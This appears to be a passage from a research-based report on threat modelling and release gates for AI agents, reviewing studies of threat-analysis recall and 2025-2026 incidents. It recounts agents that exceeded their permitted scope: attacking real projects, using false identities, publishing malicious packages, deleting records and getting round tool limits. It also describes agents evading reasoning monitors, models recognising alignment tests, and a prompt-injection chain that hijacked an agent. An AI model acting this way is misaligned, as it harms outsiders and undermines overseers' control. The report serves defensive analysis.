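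### Looking for flaws directly

Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, returned to the home monitoring system with a catalogue of 19 design flaws, each with its own yes-or-no questions. To check for missing authentication, for example, an inspector identifies the users and outside systems that can reach something valuable, and asks whether each has to prove its identity first. A "no" indicates a flaw at that point in the design. The answer key contained 48 flaws, and an inspector had to name both the flaw and its location.

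Three master's students and three doctoral students worked through the questions alone, in about two and a half hours each. Precision was 92.6% and recall was 50.4%. They found 11.5 flaws an hour, whereas the teams using STRIDE on the same system had found about 2.5 to 4.4 valid threats an hour. The researchers attribute this to closed questions, which take less thought to answer than a realistic attack takes to invent.

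This experiment counted flaws, so it is more relevant to the dispute over gates than the STRIDE experiments, but six people and one system make a very small sample. The flaws were also in the system's documentation, which deliberately contained no security requirements, and the researchers told participants to report a flaw whenever the documentation gave too little information. In a real product, a developer might have built the missing check without documenting it. In 71 of the 282 cases where a participant found or missed a flaw, the participant had noted that information was lacking.

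Even with a list of exactly what to look for, these inspectors missed half of the flaws. The best found 64% and the worst 40%. One remedy is to have two people inspect a design separately and combine their lists. If each finds half the flaws and their misses are independent, together they would find 75%. That is probably optimistic, since people with similar training who answer the same questions are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

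### Experts, and the threats that matter most

Recall gives every threat equal weight, but security teams do not. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) also considered priority, and studied seven industry experts instead of students. The experts analysed a phone app that a driver or technician uses to install new software on a vehicle's control units.

Both teams had six hours. One used ordinary STRIDE, which ranks threats after finding them. The other used a risk-first version called eSTRIDE. That team first decided which assets mattered most, marked them on the diagram, and then searched only for threats to those assets. MATRA, the method applied earlier to the booking business, also starts from the worst losses.

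| | Ordinary STRIDE | Risk-first |
|---|---|---|
| Team members | 3 | 4 |
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Valid | 12 | 13 |
| Valid and high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Valid threats per hour | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The risk-first team found all four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four more. The risk-first team described how someone could collect particular data from the app, while the STRIDE team wrote: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The researchers set entries like the STRIDE team's aside as unproven, which gave both teams a precision of 100%. Counting those entries as invalid would have lowered the STRIDE team's precision to 44%.

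With only one team for each method, the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. The risk-first team had an extra member, relied more on its product expert, and continued for about an hour after the STRIDE team finished. The researchers say that some of the differences may come from team dynamics. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to two industrial cases and reported the same pattern. The two methods produced equal numbers of threats in a given time, but the risk-first method produced twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

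That is decent evidence for starting with the assets, as the office assistant's team did. It doesn't show how good either method is in absolute terms, because the 2019 study had no complete list of threats to check the teams' findings against. Both teams may have missed a ninth high-priority threat.

### New York City Cyber Command

None of these exercises could show whether an organisation becomes safer. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, tried to find out at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. In 2017 they taught threat modelling to 25 of its staff, more than a third of the workforce, none of whom had applied such a method before.

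The method, Center of Gravity, came from nineteenth-century military strategy. An analyst picks the one asset on which everything else depends, lists what it needs to work, asks what could take those things away, and writes a plan to prevent that. Each participant had an hour of teaching and an hour to apply the method to their own job.

The participants took 37 minutes on average to produce a plan, and they proposed 147 countermeasures in total. They estimated that a third of these were new to the organisation and that nearly another third would improve existing defences. Two senior managers thought that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats listed in them, but considered only 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. The managers also spotted and rejected a fake entry that the researchers had planted.

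Stevens and colleagues then followed three of the new defences for 120 days:

- Staff had asked for more monitoring in parts of the network with poor coverage. Technicians installed 1,331 sensors there, which picked up 541 intrusion attempts that the organisation was able to verify and respond to.
- Staff had asked for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The organisation introduced it for 80 accounts. Attackers abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts, and in five cases they failed at the second step.
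- One analyst had recommended a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. In a 24-hour trial, 17 security researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server, and the organisation repaired them.

These defences can reasonably be attributed to the exercise, because the researchers counted only measures that participants had recommended in their plans and that the organisation had not previously had in those places. That is a good result for two hours of staff time, particularly as the organisation already followed the usual security standards.

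The study can't show that threat modelling, rather than some other use of the two hours, made the difference, because no comparison group spent the time differently. If the researchers had simply asked each employee what worried them most, with management's backing, someone might well have mentioned multi-factor authentication. Participants had also volunteered, so the most interested staff may have signed up.

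The 541 attempts also need careful interpretation, because new sensors on unmonitored computers will record attacks no matter who suggested installing them. The engineer in charge said that all the attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have. The five accounts are better evidence, since the attackers had apparently got past the password.

Testers found the three server flaws, which were real. Threat modelling didn't find them itself, but it led the organisation to invite the testers. People who would rather rely on testing could cite this result, though supporters of a gate could answer that nobody had invited the testers until an analyst worked out that automated scanners weren't enough.

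The study was also about defending an organisation that was already running. Nobody held back a release, so the study offers no direct evidence on what a release gate adds.

### When an AI model does the analysis

If people miss half or more of the flaws they look for, an AI model might do better because it can work through a checklist without fatigue. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested this on two programs deliberately built with known flaws for security training. AzureGoat, a web application on Microsoft's cloud, has 7 known flaws. VulnBank, a pretend bank, has 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

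The researchers compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which uses a fixed library to derive threats from a diagram. Neither tool received the list of flaws. For each flaw, an expert then checked whether at least one reported threat described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
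|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, diagram and description | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, the same | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, with some project documents | 54 of 63 | not tested |
| VulnBank, with more documents | 52 of 63 | not tested |
| VulnBank, both document runs merged | 58 of 63 | not tested |

One of the three AzureGoat flaws that Microsoft's tool missed was an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of missing ownership check as in the gym's booking system. In VulnBank, Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best runs covered all of them. A fixed library can't flag a kind of flaw that nobody has added to it. The gap narrows without the AI flaws, but ThreMoLIA's merged result still covers 48 of the other 53, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

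The main comparison, 58 against 35, overstates the new tool's advantage. ThreMoLIA had extra documents, its score combined two sets of results, and the researchers ran each configuration three times to even out the model's variability. They ran Microsoft's tool once, on the diagram and description alone. With comparable input, ThreMoLIA still led clearly on VulnBank, 46 to 35, but missed 17 flaws.

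Merging two runs of the same tool improves recall, but by less than it would if the runs missed flaws independently, because the tool tends to overlook the same things. One document run missed 9 flaws and the other missed 11. If those misses had been independent, the runs would have had only one or two in common, but they had five.

The scoring also didn't penalise false alarms. A tool that listed every weakness in a security textbook would have scored close to 63 out of 63, but a reviewer would have had to check the whole list. Adamov and colleagues correctly argue that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, and their tool discards entries that a second language-model check identifies as invented. But they leave measuring precision to a later paper, so a company can't yet work out how many hours of checking it would take to find each extra flaw.

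Another reason for caution is that the researchers built one of the tools they compared, and matching a threat to a flaw takes judgement. For example, a general warning about unchecked input might or might not count as finding a particular flaw. Both applications are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen descriptions of their flaws in training. The researchers changed the names to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

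*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and reached a much less favourable result. The study collected 56 threat models that six AI tools had produced for two systems using biometric authentication, such as face recognition. Software compared them, by similarity of meaning, with four sets of threats representing the work of human novices and experts. The AI tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but overall performance was low, and the tools were especially poor at producing the threats that experts had listed. How users prompted a tool mattered about as much as its underlying model's reasoning ability.

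The two results conflict less than they appear to. The benchmark counted threats and measured agreement with people, so a correct threat that no human had thought of did not count in the tool's favour. The test applications contain the kinds of flaws taught in security courses, and AI models were trained on a lot of that material. An AI tool may well be good at finding common mistakes but weak at finding the unusual ones that an expert would notice.

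Generic, textbook-sounding threat descriptions are also a problem in themselves. In their workshop slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti give the example of a tool that listed as a threat the advice to log all login attempts with their times and IP addresses. That is a countermeasure, and it would fit nearly any system. They want a threat description to identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system in question. A release gate could make these the minimum requirements for each entry, whether a person or a tool wrote it.

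ASTRIDE is the only one of these tools designed specifically for AI agents, and its evaluation is the weakest. Bandara and colleagues set aside about 200 of their computer-generated diagrams for testing, enough to calculate precision and recall, but they report neither. They present training error curves, which they say show signs of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), and a few examples from before and after training. In one example, a model that had found only prompt injection in a diagram also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use after training, both categories that ASTRIDE's training data was built to teach.

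Results with models from 2026 are scarce. *SMSI* (2026) tested Gemma-4 26B, a fairly small model, on the related task of matching known vulnerabilities to the techniques attackers use to exploit them. Across 419 vulnerabilities, the model's first suggestion was right 52% of the time, but its top five suggestions contained only 35% of all the correct techniques. Because the flaws in this task are already known, the results are weak evidence of how well a model would find new ones in a design. Stronger models would probably beat GPT-5's scores on VulnBank, but any figure for them is a guess until someone measures it.

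Even less evidence exists about reviewers, although a gate depends on them. In all these studies, people or tools wrote threat models, but nobody tested whether a second person could tell a good one from a bad one. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) describes an experiment that tests part of this skill. Four groups of participants read ready-made threats to two systems and pick out the realistic ones, and two of the groups can consult a language model. The paper reports the design and a pilot but no main results. Even the full experiment would show only how well reviewers reject unrealistic threats, and not whether they notice missing ones, which is harder.

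### What carries over to AI agents

Of the systems analysed in these experiments on recall, VulnBank's AI customer support is the closest to an AI agent. Applying the figures to agents is therefore an extrapolation, but there are no others. Recall is easier to interpret as the number of items an analysis missed for each one it found.

| Analysis | Counted | Recall | Missed for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
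| Student teams, STRIDE (Scandariato and colleagues, core study) | Threats | 36% | 1.8 |
| The same, third year | Threats | 31% | 2.2 |
| Students with inspection questions (Tuma and colleagues) | Flaws | 50% | 1.0 |
| Microsoft's tool on VulnBank (Adamov and colleagues) | Flaws | 56% | 0.8 |
| ThreMoLIA on VulnBank, diagram and description | Flaws | 73% | 0.4 |
| ThreMoLIA on VulnBank, merged | Flaws | 92% | 0.1 |

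Suppose the office assistant's team reports finding and repairing six flaws. If the team's recall was 50%, about six more remain. The long list of repairs is partly evidence that the design had many flaws to begin with.

A review that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has a 50% chance of having one serious flaw, and the review would catch it half the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75). With a recall of 36%, the chance would fall to 39%, and with ThreMoLIA's best recall of 92%, to about 7%. If the agent had four serious flaws, and the review had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would catch all four only one time in sixteen.

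For a single human review of an agent, 50% recall is probably a generous assumption. The inspectors who found half the flaws had questions written for exactly the flaws on the answer key. Nobody has a comparably complete list for agents, and the lists from OWASP and others are new and still changing. The diagram may also leave out access that somebody granted through a settings page. Professionals may well do better than students, and a company could combine a human analysis with an AI tool's, but the reasons to expect lower recall are stronger.

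Precision was usually much better than recall, which supports using a gate to block releases more than to approve them. Reviewers can check a reported flaw before blocking a release, but they may approve a release with flaws that nobody found. A company that approves the office assistant should therefore keep limits such as the list of approved addresses, even if the reviewers found no attack that those limits would stop.

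## What agent tests and incidents show about missed threats

For each published case involving an AI agent, one can ask whether someone could have predicted the problem from a description of the system, whether anyone had written it down, and whether a release gate would have held the agent back until someone dealt with it. The cases can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody knows how many flaws those agents had in total.

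### What outside testers found in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had early access and used it to learn how the system was built. Its experts later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown flaws. The flaws could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

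The threat was foreseeable, because any data flow diagram of the product would show an agent holding a user's logged-in sessions, and "an outsider takes over the session" is an obvious threat to list. Finding the two flaws, however, required probing the software. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a threat model, so the public can't tell whether the company had listed the threat.

CAISI's experts nearly dismissed the two flaws they had found because other protections in the product seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A reviewer who scored the flaws as ordinary software bugs would probably have rated them Low, on the unstated assumption that an attacker could not hijack the agent. A threat model should state that assumption so that a second reader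 can challenge it.

By this report's definition, these were escaped flaws. The same test might have caught them before launch, and the testers already had access. OpenAI repaired both within one business day, which supporters of releasing first and fixing later could fairly cite. That speed depended on OpenAI running the service itself, so one repair protected every user, and on the finders reporting the flaws instead of exploiting them.

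Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse of OpenAI's products. Between May and August 2025, its testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A careful diagram is good at exposing such flaws because it shows paths that bypass a check.

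The number may include flaws reported after release, because the work continued through the launches of both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI doesn't say which reports came before either one. The US government's statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), contains no figures. The UK testers also had help that no attacker would get, including prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitored users.

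Another outside tester, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, VentureBeat reported. FAR.AI also objected that the product's safety relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. A threat model is meant to record design criticisms like this one, which a count of successful attacks would leave out.

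### The UK institute's own cyber tests

A year later, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The institute was using the system to test agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert.

The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, but the institute says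 several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The institute had given these agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of a sandbox, no outsider had attacked them, and no one had told them to deceive anybody.

By late July, several documents had described the general threat. NIST's list of risks already included models that cause harm without being compromised. Anthropic's risk document on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had recorded the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. On 21 July, UK AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).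 UK AISI's agents began to misbehave on 25 July.

The institute had also considered internet access and judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The failure was therefore mainly an outdated acceptance of risk, rather than a threat missing from the list. The institute had also misjudged the threat itself, because it did not expect agents to use the connection against people.

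A gate might have stopped the tests, because a reviewer would have had good reason to question the agents' network access. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the reviewer should have asked why these tests were different. One reason for the access was to let agents download tools, which doesn't require permission to post messages or create accounts. A simple list of approved sites might not have helped, since it would probably have included GitHub, the code-sharing site where the most serious case took place. It would have been more useful to limit what the agents could do there.

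A reviewer could also have approved the tests. The institute says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to leave outsiders alone, and a reviewer who shared that view would have seen no reason to delay. A gate would have required a second look, which has some value, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a better decision.

Some task prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. A second person attempting the task would find this sort of error. Misconfigured prompts can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

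The AI Security Institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had made the three changes described earlier. Internet access used to be the default and now needs a justification each time. The institute's new design rule is to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. It made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and institute staff described them on 1 October as a first phase. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in August that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

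### Would an instruction have been enough?

The easiest countermeasure would have been a sentence telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October 2026, introduced a follow-up study directly relevant to this countermeasure.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the worst run just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced the internet with a simulator, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that stated or suggested the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

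Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Yet when the researchers asked it directly after about four edits, most of its answers described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%).

That 12% is not the failure rate for an ordinary run, because the model was already about to attack, and an operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it. But the result is a good reason to back up a written rule with a limit outside the model, as with any other defence that relies on the model.

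A gate that tests an agent's understanding by asking it questions would also have given misleading results. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have done better partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

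The same problem affects the larger red-teaming exercises of 2026. The institute's researchers ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios and found that other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack as Mythos 5. An earlier UK AISI post reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than previous OpenAI models. In Anthropic's own simulated exercise, which had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are high for any entry in a threat model, but they may overstate or understate how often models would act this way outside a simulation. A model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, or better when it thinks someone is grading it.

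### Anthropic's evaluations and internal use

The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. In four other incidents, a configuration error left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during security exercises that were meant to be offline. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September, describes more serious consequences than those in the institute's case. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records.

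A data flow diagram drawn from the exercise's documentation would have shown no connection to the internet, and a reviewer who read only the diagram would have approved it. To find the connection, someone would have had to try loading an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic believes these incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is therefore the clearest case where a gate could have worked, provided it required the isolation to be tested as well as described.

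Anthropic's pre-release tests also missed the behaviour. The company says its auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added one. The tests' failure to catch the behaviour counts against letting tests alone decide a release.

When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live monitors that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A threat model that lists monitoring as a countermeasure should therefore state what the monitor examines, since one that judges actions is harder to mislead.

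In October the company reported a further set of cases, milder and more ordinary. They came from evaluations and from internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police
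- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting round the limits of the agent's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

A team could have predicted all four kinds by asking what an agent might do when something blocks its task. The fourth is the easiest to overlook because designers think of a limit on the fetching tool as protection, and the usual diagram shows the agent on the trusted side of it.

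Anthropic held a new 24-hour alignment review, a gate of sorts, before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in 24 hours. The institute concludes that evaluation before deployment is necessary but that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

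That goes a little further than the example supports. A 24-hour behavioural review is a brief test, and it does not show what a full analysis of the agent's access would have achieved. But the example is strong evidence against a gate whose reviewers expect to observe in one day what takes an agent many hours to do. The runs in Anthropic's four earlier incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

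### An analysis that looks only for attackers

Much of the method described earlier starts with a hostile outsider, and so does one of the fixed blockers suggested for the gate. That blocker stops a release if "text from outsiders can set off an irreversible action, with no check outside the model". The UK institute's agents would have passed it, because they were set off by their assigned task rather than by an outsider's text. A better version would block any agent that can take an irreversible action against outsiders without a check outside the model, whatever prompted the action.

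One of Anthropic's risk reports covers an AI model that misuses powerful access inside an organisation. But such reports deal with catastrophes, and a product team's threat model deals with attackers, so both can omit an agent that deceives a stranger to finish its task.

The remedy is to ask a second question about each part of the diagram. For the office assistant, it might go like this:

| Part of the system | Question about an attacker | Question about the agent |
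|---|---|---|
| Outgoing email | Can a stranger make the assistant send the payroll file? | If a receipt is missing, might it write to the restaurant under a false pretext? |
| Expense system | Can a stranger get a false claim paid? | If the system rejects a claim, might the assistant change the date until it goes through? |
| Approved addresses | Can an attacker add an address? | If the list blocks a message, might the assistant look for another way to send it? |
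| Notes | Can an attacker plant an instruction? | Might the assistant record a forbidden workaround for its later sessions to use? |

The last row has a precedent. UK AISI reported that one of the agents in the UK tests left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. A diagram of a single run would have shown only one agent, with no channel to any others.

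None of these incidents, from the UK tests to the false police tip, involved a product launch, which also supports the earlier advice and the official guidance on threat modelling for internal tests. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly says that risks now emerge during development.

It is less clear who should run such a gate when one organisation makes the model and another tests it. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A developer can enforce such conditions by withholding access, so they constrain a careless tester more than any guidance does.

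### Threats on lists and threats in experiments

Researchers have tested some of the threats in the published catalogues far more than others. To measure the difference, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, mapped known threats from 66 studies of agent security published since 2022. They then marked on the map what 22 red-teaming studies had tried in experiments, and examined 11 benchmarks (standard sets of tests).

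Each threat gets four labels: the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the type of agent on which someone has tried it. The poisoned note in the office assistant, for example, affects memory, enters through the boundary with outside correspondents, and violates the integrity of the notes. The relevant experiments would be those on single agents with a memory.

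The experiments cluster around attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly on agents working alone. Baek and colleagues found less coverage of several other kinds of threat:

- threats that persist over time or develop over long tasks
- threats that arise between agents and people
- threats in complex groups of agents, or that spread through a whole system

Most of the summer's incidents fall in the second group. Agents worked for many hours, tried to manipulate people, and in one case passed material to other agents. Researchers had put most of their effort elsewhere, probably because testing a single poisoned email takes far fewer resources than testing a two-day task involving several people.

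Baek and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. They counted only red-teaming studies that had released material others could inspect, such as code or attack prompts, so a gap on their map may reflect unreleased material rather than missing research. Ten of the 11 benchmarks come from studies already among the 22, so the two sets of evidence overlap. The comparison also doesn't include companies' private tests.

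The map still gives a reviewer at a gate reason to be careful with likelihood ratings. If the team rates prompt injection as High, many experiments can support or correct that rating. But a Low rating for "the agent misleads the finance clerk over several weeks" may reflect only a lack of experiments, and the team should note this in the threat model.

### The trouble with hindsight

Warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. The institute's finding about cheating now looks like one, but it is one of dozens of posts on that list, and most of the others turned out not to be warnings. A fairer test of foresight would give analysts the set-up documents from early July, without the incident report, and count how many wrote down that an agent might act against strangers.

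Incidents also go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents in August, seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A company's clean record could therefore mean that its agents are safe or that it never searched.

The number of runs also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten bad runs in the UK tests to Mythos 5, and the other counts follow from the institute's report. The last row combines Fortune's account of the first search with the number of runs behind the three incidents that search found.

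| Tests | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| UK institute, the five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic, first search | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The models and tasks differed between the first row and the last, the institute had opened the internet in every run, and Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems, so the gap between those rows does not show who tested more carefully. Even with zero in 44 runs, the five other models could still have an average rate of over 6%.

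Lists of incidents leave out the harm that somebody prevented. Suppose a gate reviews 50 agents, ten of which would have caused an incident, and its reviewers fix eight of those ten. The public sees two incidents, both from agents that the gate approved, and concludes that the gate doesn't work. The public record would be the same at a company where only two agents were dangerous and the gate fixed nothing.

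## How often a threat model should be reviewed

The UK institute's agents had internet access because staff had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. If the threat model had been reviewed only once, before the first test, that judgement would have applied to every later model. A release gate therefore needs a rule for when an approval expires.

### At release, on a calendar or after a change

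A company can review a threat model once, when it releases the agent. It can also repeat the review at fixed intervals, or whenever a listed event occurs, such as an incident or a new model, tool, permission, data source or user group.

Suppose the company approves the office assistant on 1 January, and three things change during the year:

| Change | Review at release only | Review every six months | Review on events |
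|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: the team adds a calendar tool | Never | 1 July, four months late | Before the tool goes live |
| 1 May: an administrator opens the payroll folder to the assistant | Never | 1 July, two months late | Before the change, if the administrator reports it |
| 1 August: the supplier alters the language model | Never | 1 January, five months late | When somebody notices |

Reviewing only at release suits a product that stays the same, which few agents do. Scheduled reviews work even if nobody notices a change, but a change waits half an interval on average, and the company pays for a full review even after six months without changes. Reviews triggered by events are best for deliberate changes because they can happen before the change takes effect. They fail when nobody recognises the event, or when a hurried developer describes a new permission as a minor setting. Where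 possible, the list of triggering events should name things that software can detect, such as a difference in the exported permissions.

The events matter for different reasons:

- **New model:** it may obey hidden instructions more often, or get round a limit that stopped the old one.
- **New tool or permission:** the same mistake can now do more damage.
- **New data source:** strangers may be able to write to it.
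- **New user group:** if the company opens an internal assistant to customers, any user could be an attacker.
- **Incident:** an assumption in the threat model was probably wrong. This includes incidents at other organisations with similar agents.

The UK AI Security Institute published its finding that models cheated in its cyber evaluations four days before its own agents began to misbehave. Few organisations could finish a full review in that time, so they should respond to a serious warning by narrowing the agent's access first, then complete the review before restoring it. The institute followed that order after its incident and resumed most of its evaluations about nine weeks after the first alert.

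### Changes the company didn't make

Many companies rent their language model from a supplier and reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The supplier can retrain or replace the model without changing its name. The company's code, diagram and permissions stay the same, but the assistant may now respond differently to a hostile email.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers help operators with such changes, for example through versioned APIs and preview access. With a versioned API, the company knows when the model changes and can stay on one version until it has tested the next. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the company can delay a new model while reviewing it but can't avoid it permanently.

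Tools can change unnoticed too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a malicious calculator plugin that waits for particular prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. They also list update channels as a way for an attacker to keep a hold on an agent. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, so a supplier could change which tool the assistant picks by rewriting a tool's description.

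Some changes happen outside the agent. If other agents start to rely on its output, as they did in the directorate's procurement scenario, the same error does more harm than the threat model accounts for.

Automatic checks can find many of these changes between reviews. The directorate recommends auditing privilege changes for drift and restricting agents to approved tools and versions. A program could compare the office assistant's current permissions and version numbers with the approved record every night.

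A repeated test might detect a model that has changed behind the same version number, which that comparison would miss. Suppose the assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 1% of test emails at release. In a run of 300 emails, the company would expect about three failures, or about 15 if the rate rose to 5%. An alarm set at ten failures would go off by chance about once in a thousand runs, and would catch the rise more than nine times in ten. The test would detect only changes that affect how the assistant handles those emails, so the team should replace some of them regularly.

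### Intervals and triggers in existing rules

The Australian guidance on agents recommends "regular" third-party reviews of privileged architectures but doesn't specify how often. It also recommends updating risk models as attackers' methods change. The guidance is much more exact about software checks: an agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call. It may leave the frequency of reviews open because each one takes a person days, while a machine can check an identity thousands of times a day.

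The UK code requires the analysis to be repeated when settings change, but only recommends regular reviews of the threat model. It also recommends that developers document a suggested review frequency, and leaves the choice of frequency to them because they know the product.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs its safety and security chapter to assess its own safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip that update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with a suitable reference model.

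If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Giving the model access to more tools is one of the code's examples of such a change.

| Rule | Fixed interval | Events that call for a review or update |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate on agents | "Regular", with no number | New trends in attacks |
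| Australian Signals Directorate on test environments | None in its key actions | Lessons from incidents and evaluations |
| UK government code | "Regular", with no number | New or updated settings; major updates call for new security tests |
| EU code by Samwald and colleagues, company's safety framework | 12 months | Material changes in development methods or risks; serious incidents and near misses |
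| EU code by Samwald and colleagues, report on a model | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | New tools, capabilities or uses; incidents with the same or a similar model |

The EU code also requires signatories to describe and justify, in their safety frameworks, the points at which they will run lighter evaluations between full assessments. They can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development or user access. Like the code's go/no-go decision, these evaluations concern the model, not any one agent's permissions.

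Rules for payment cards and medical devices mostly concern ordinary software, but they too tend to combine a regular cycle with extra work after a significant change or a critical flaw. They are a precedent for doing both, but not evidence for how often an agent's threat model should be reviewed.

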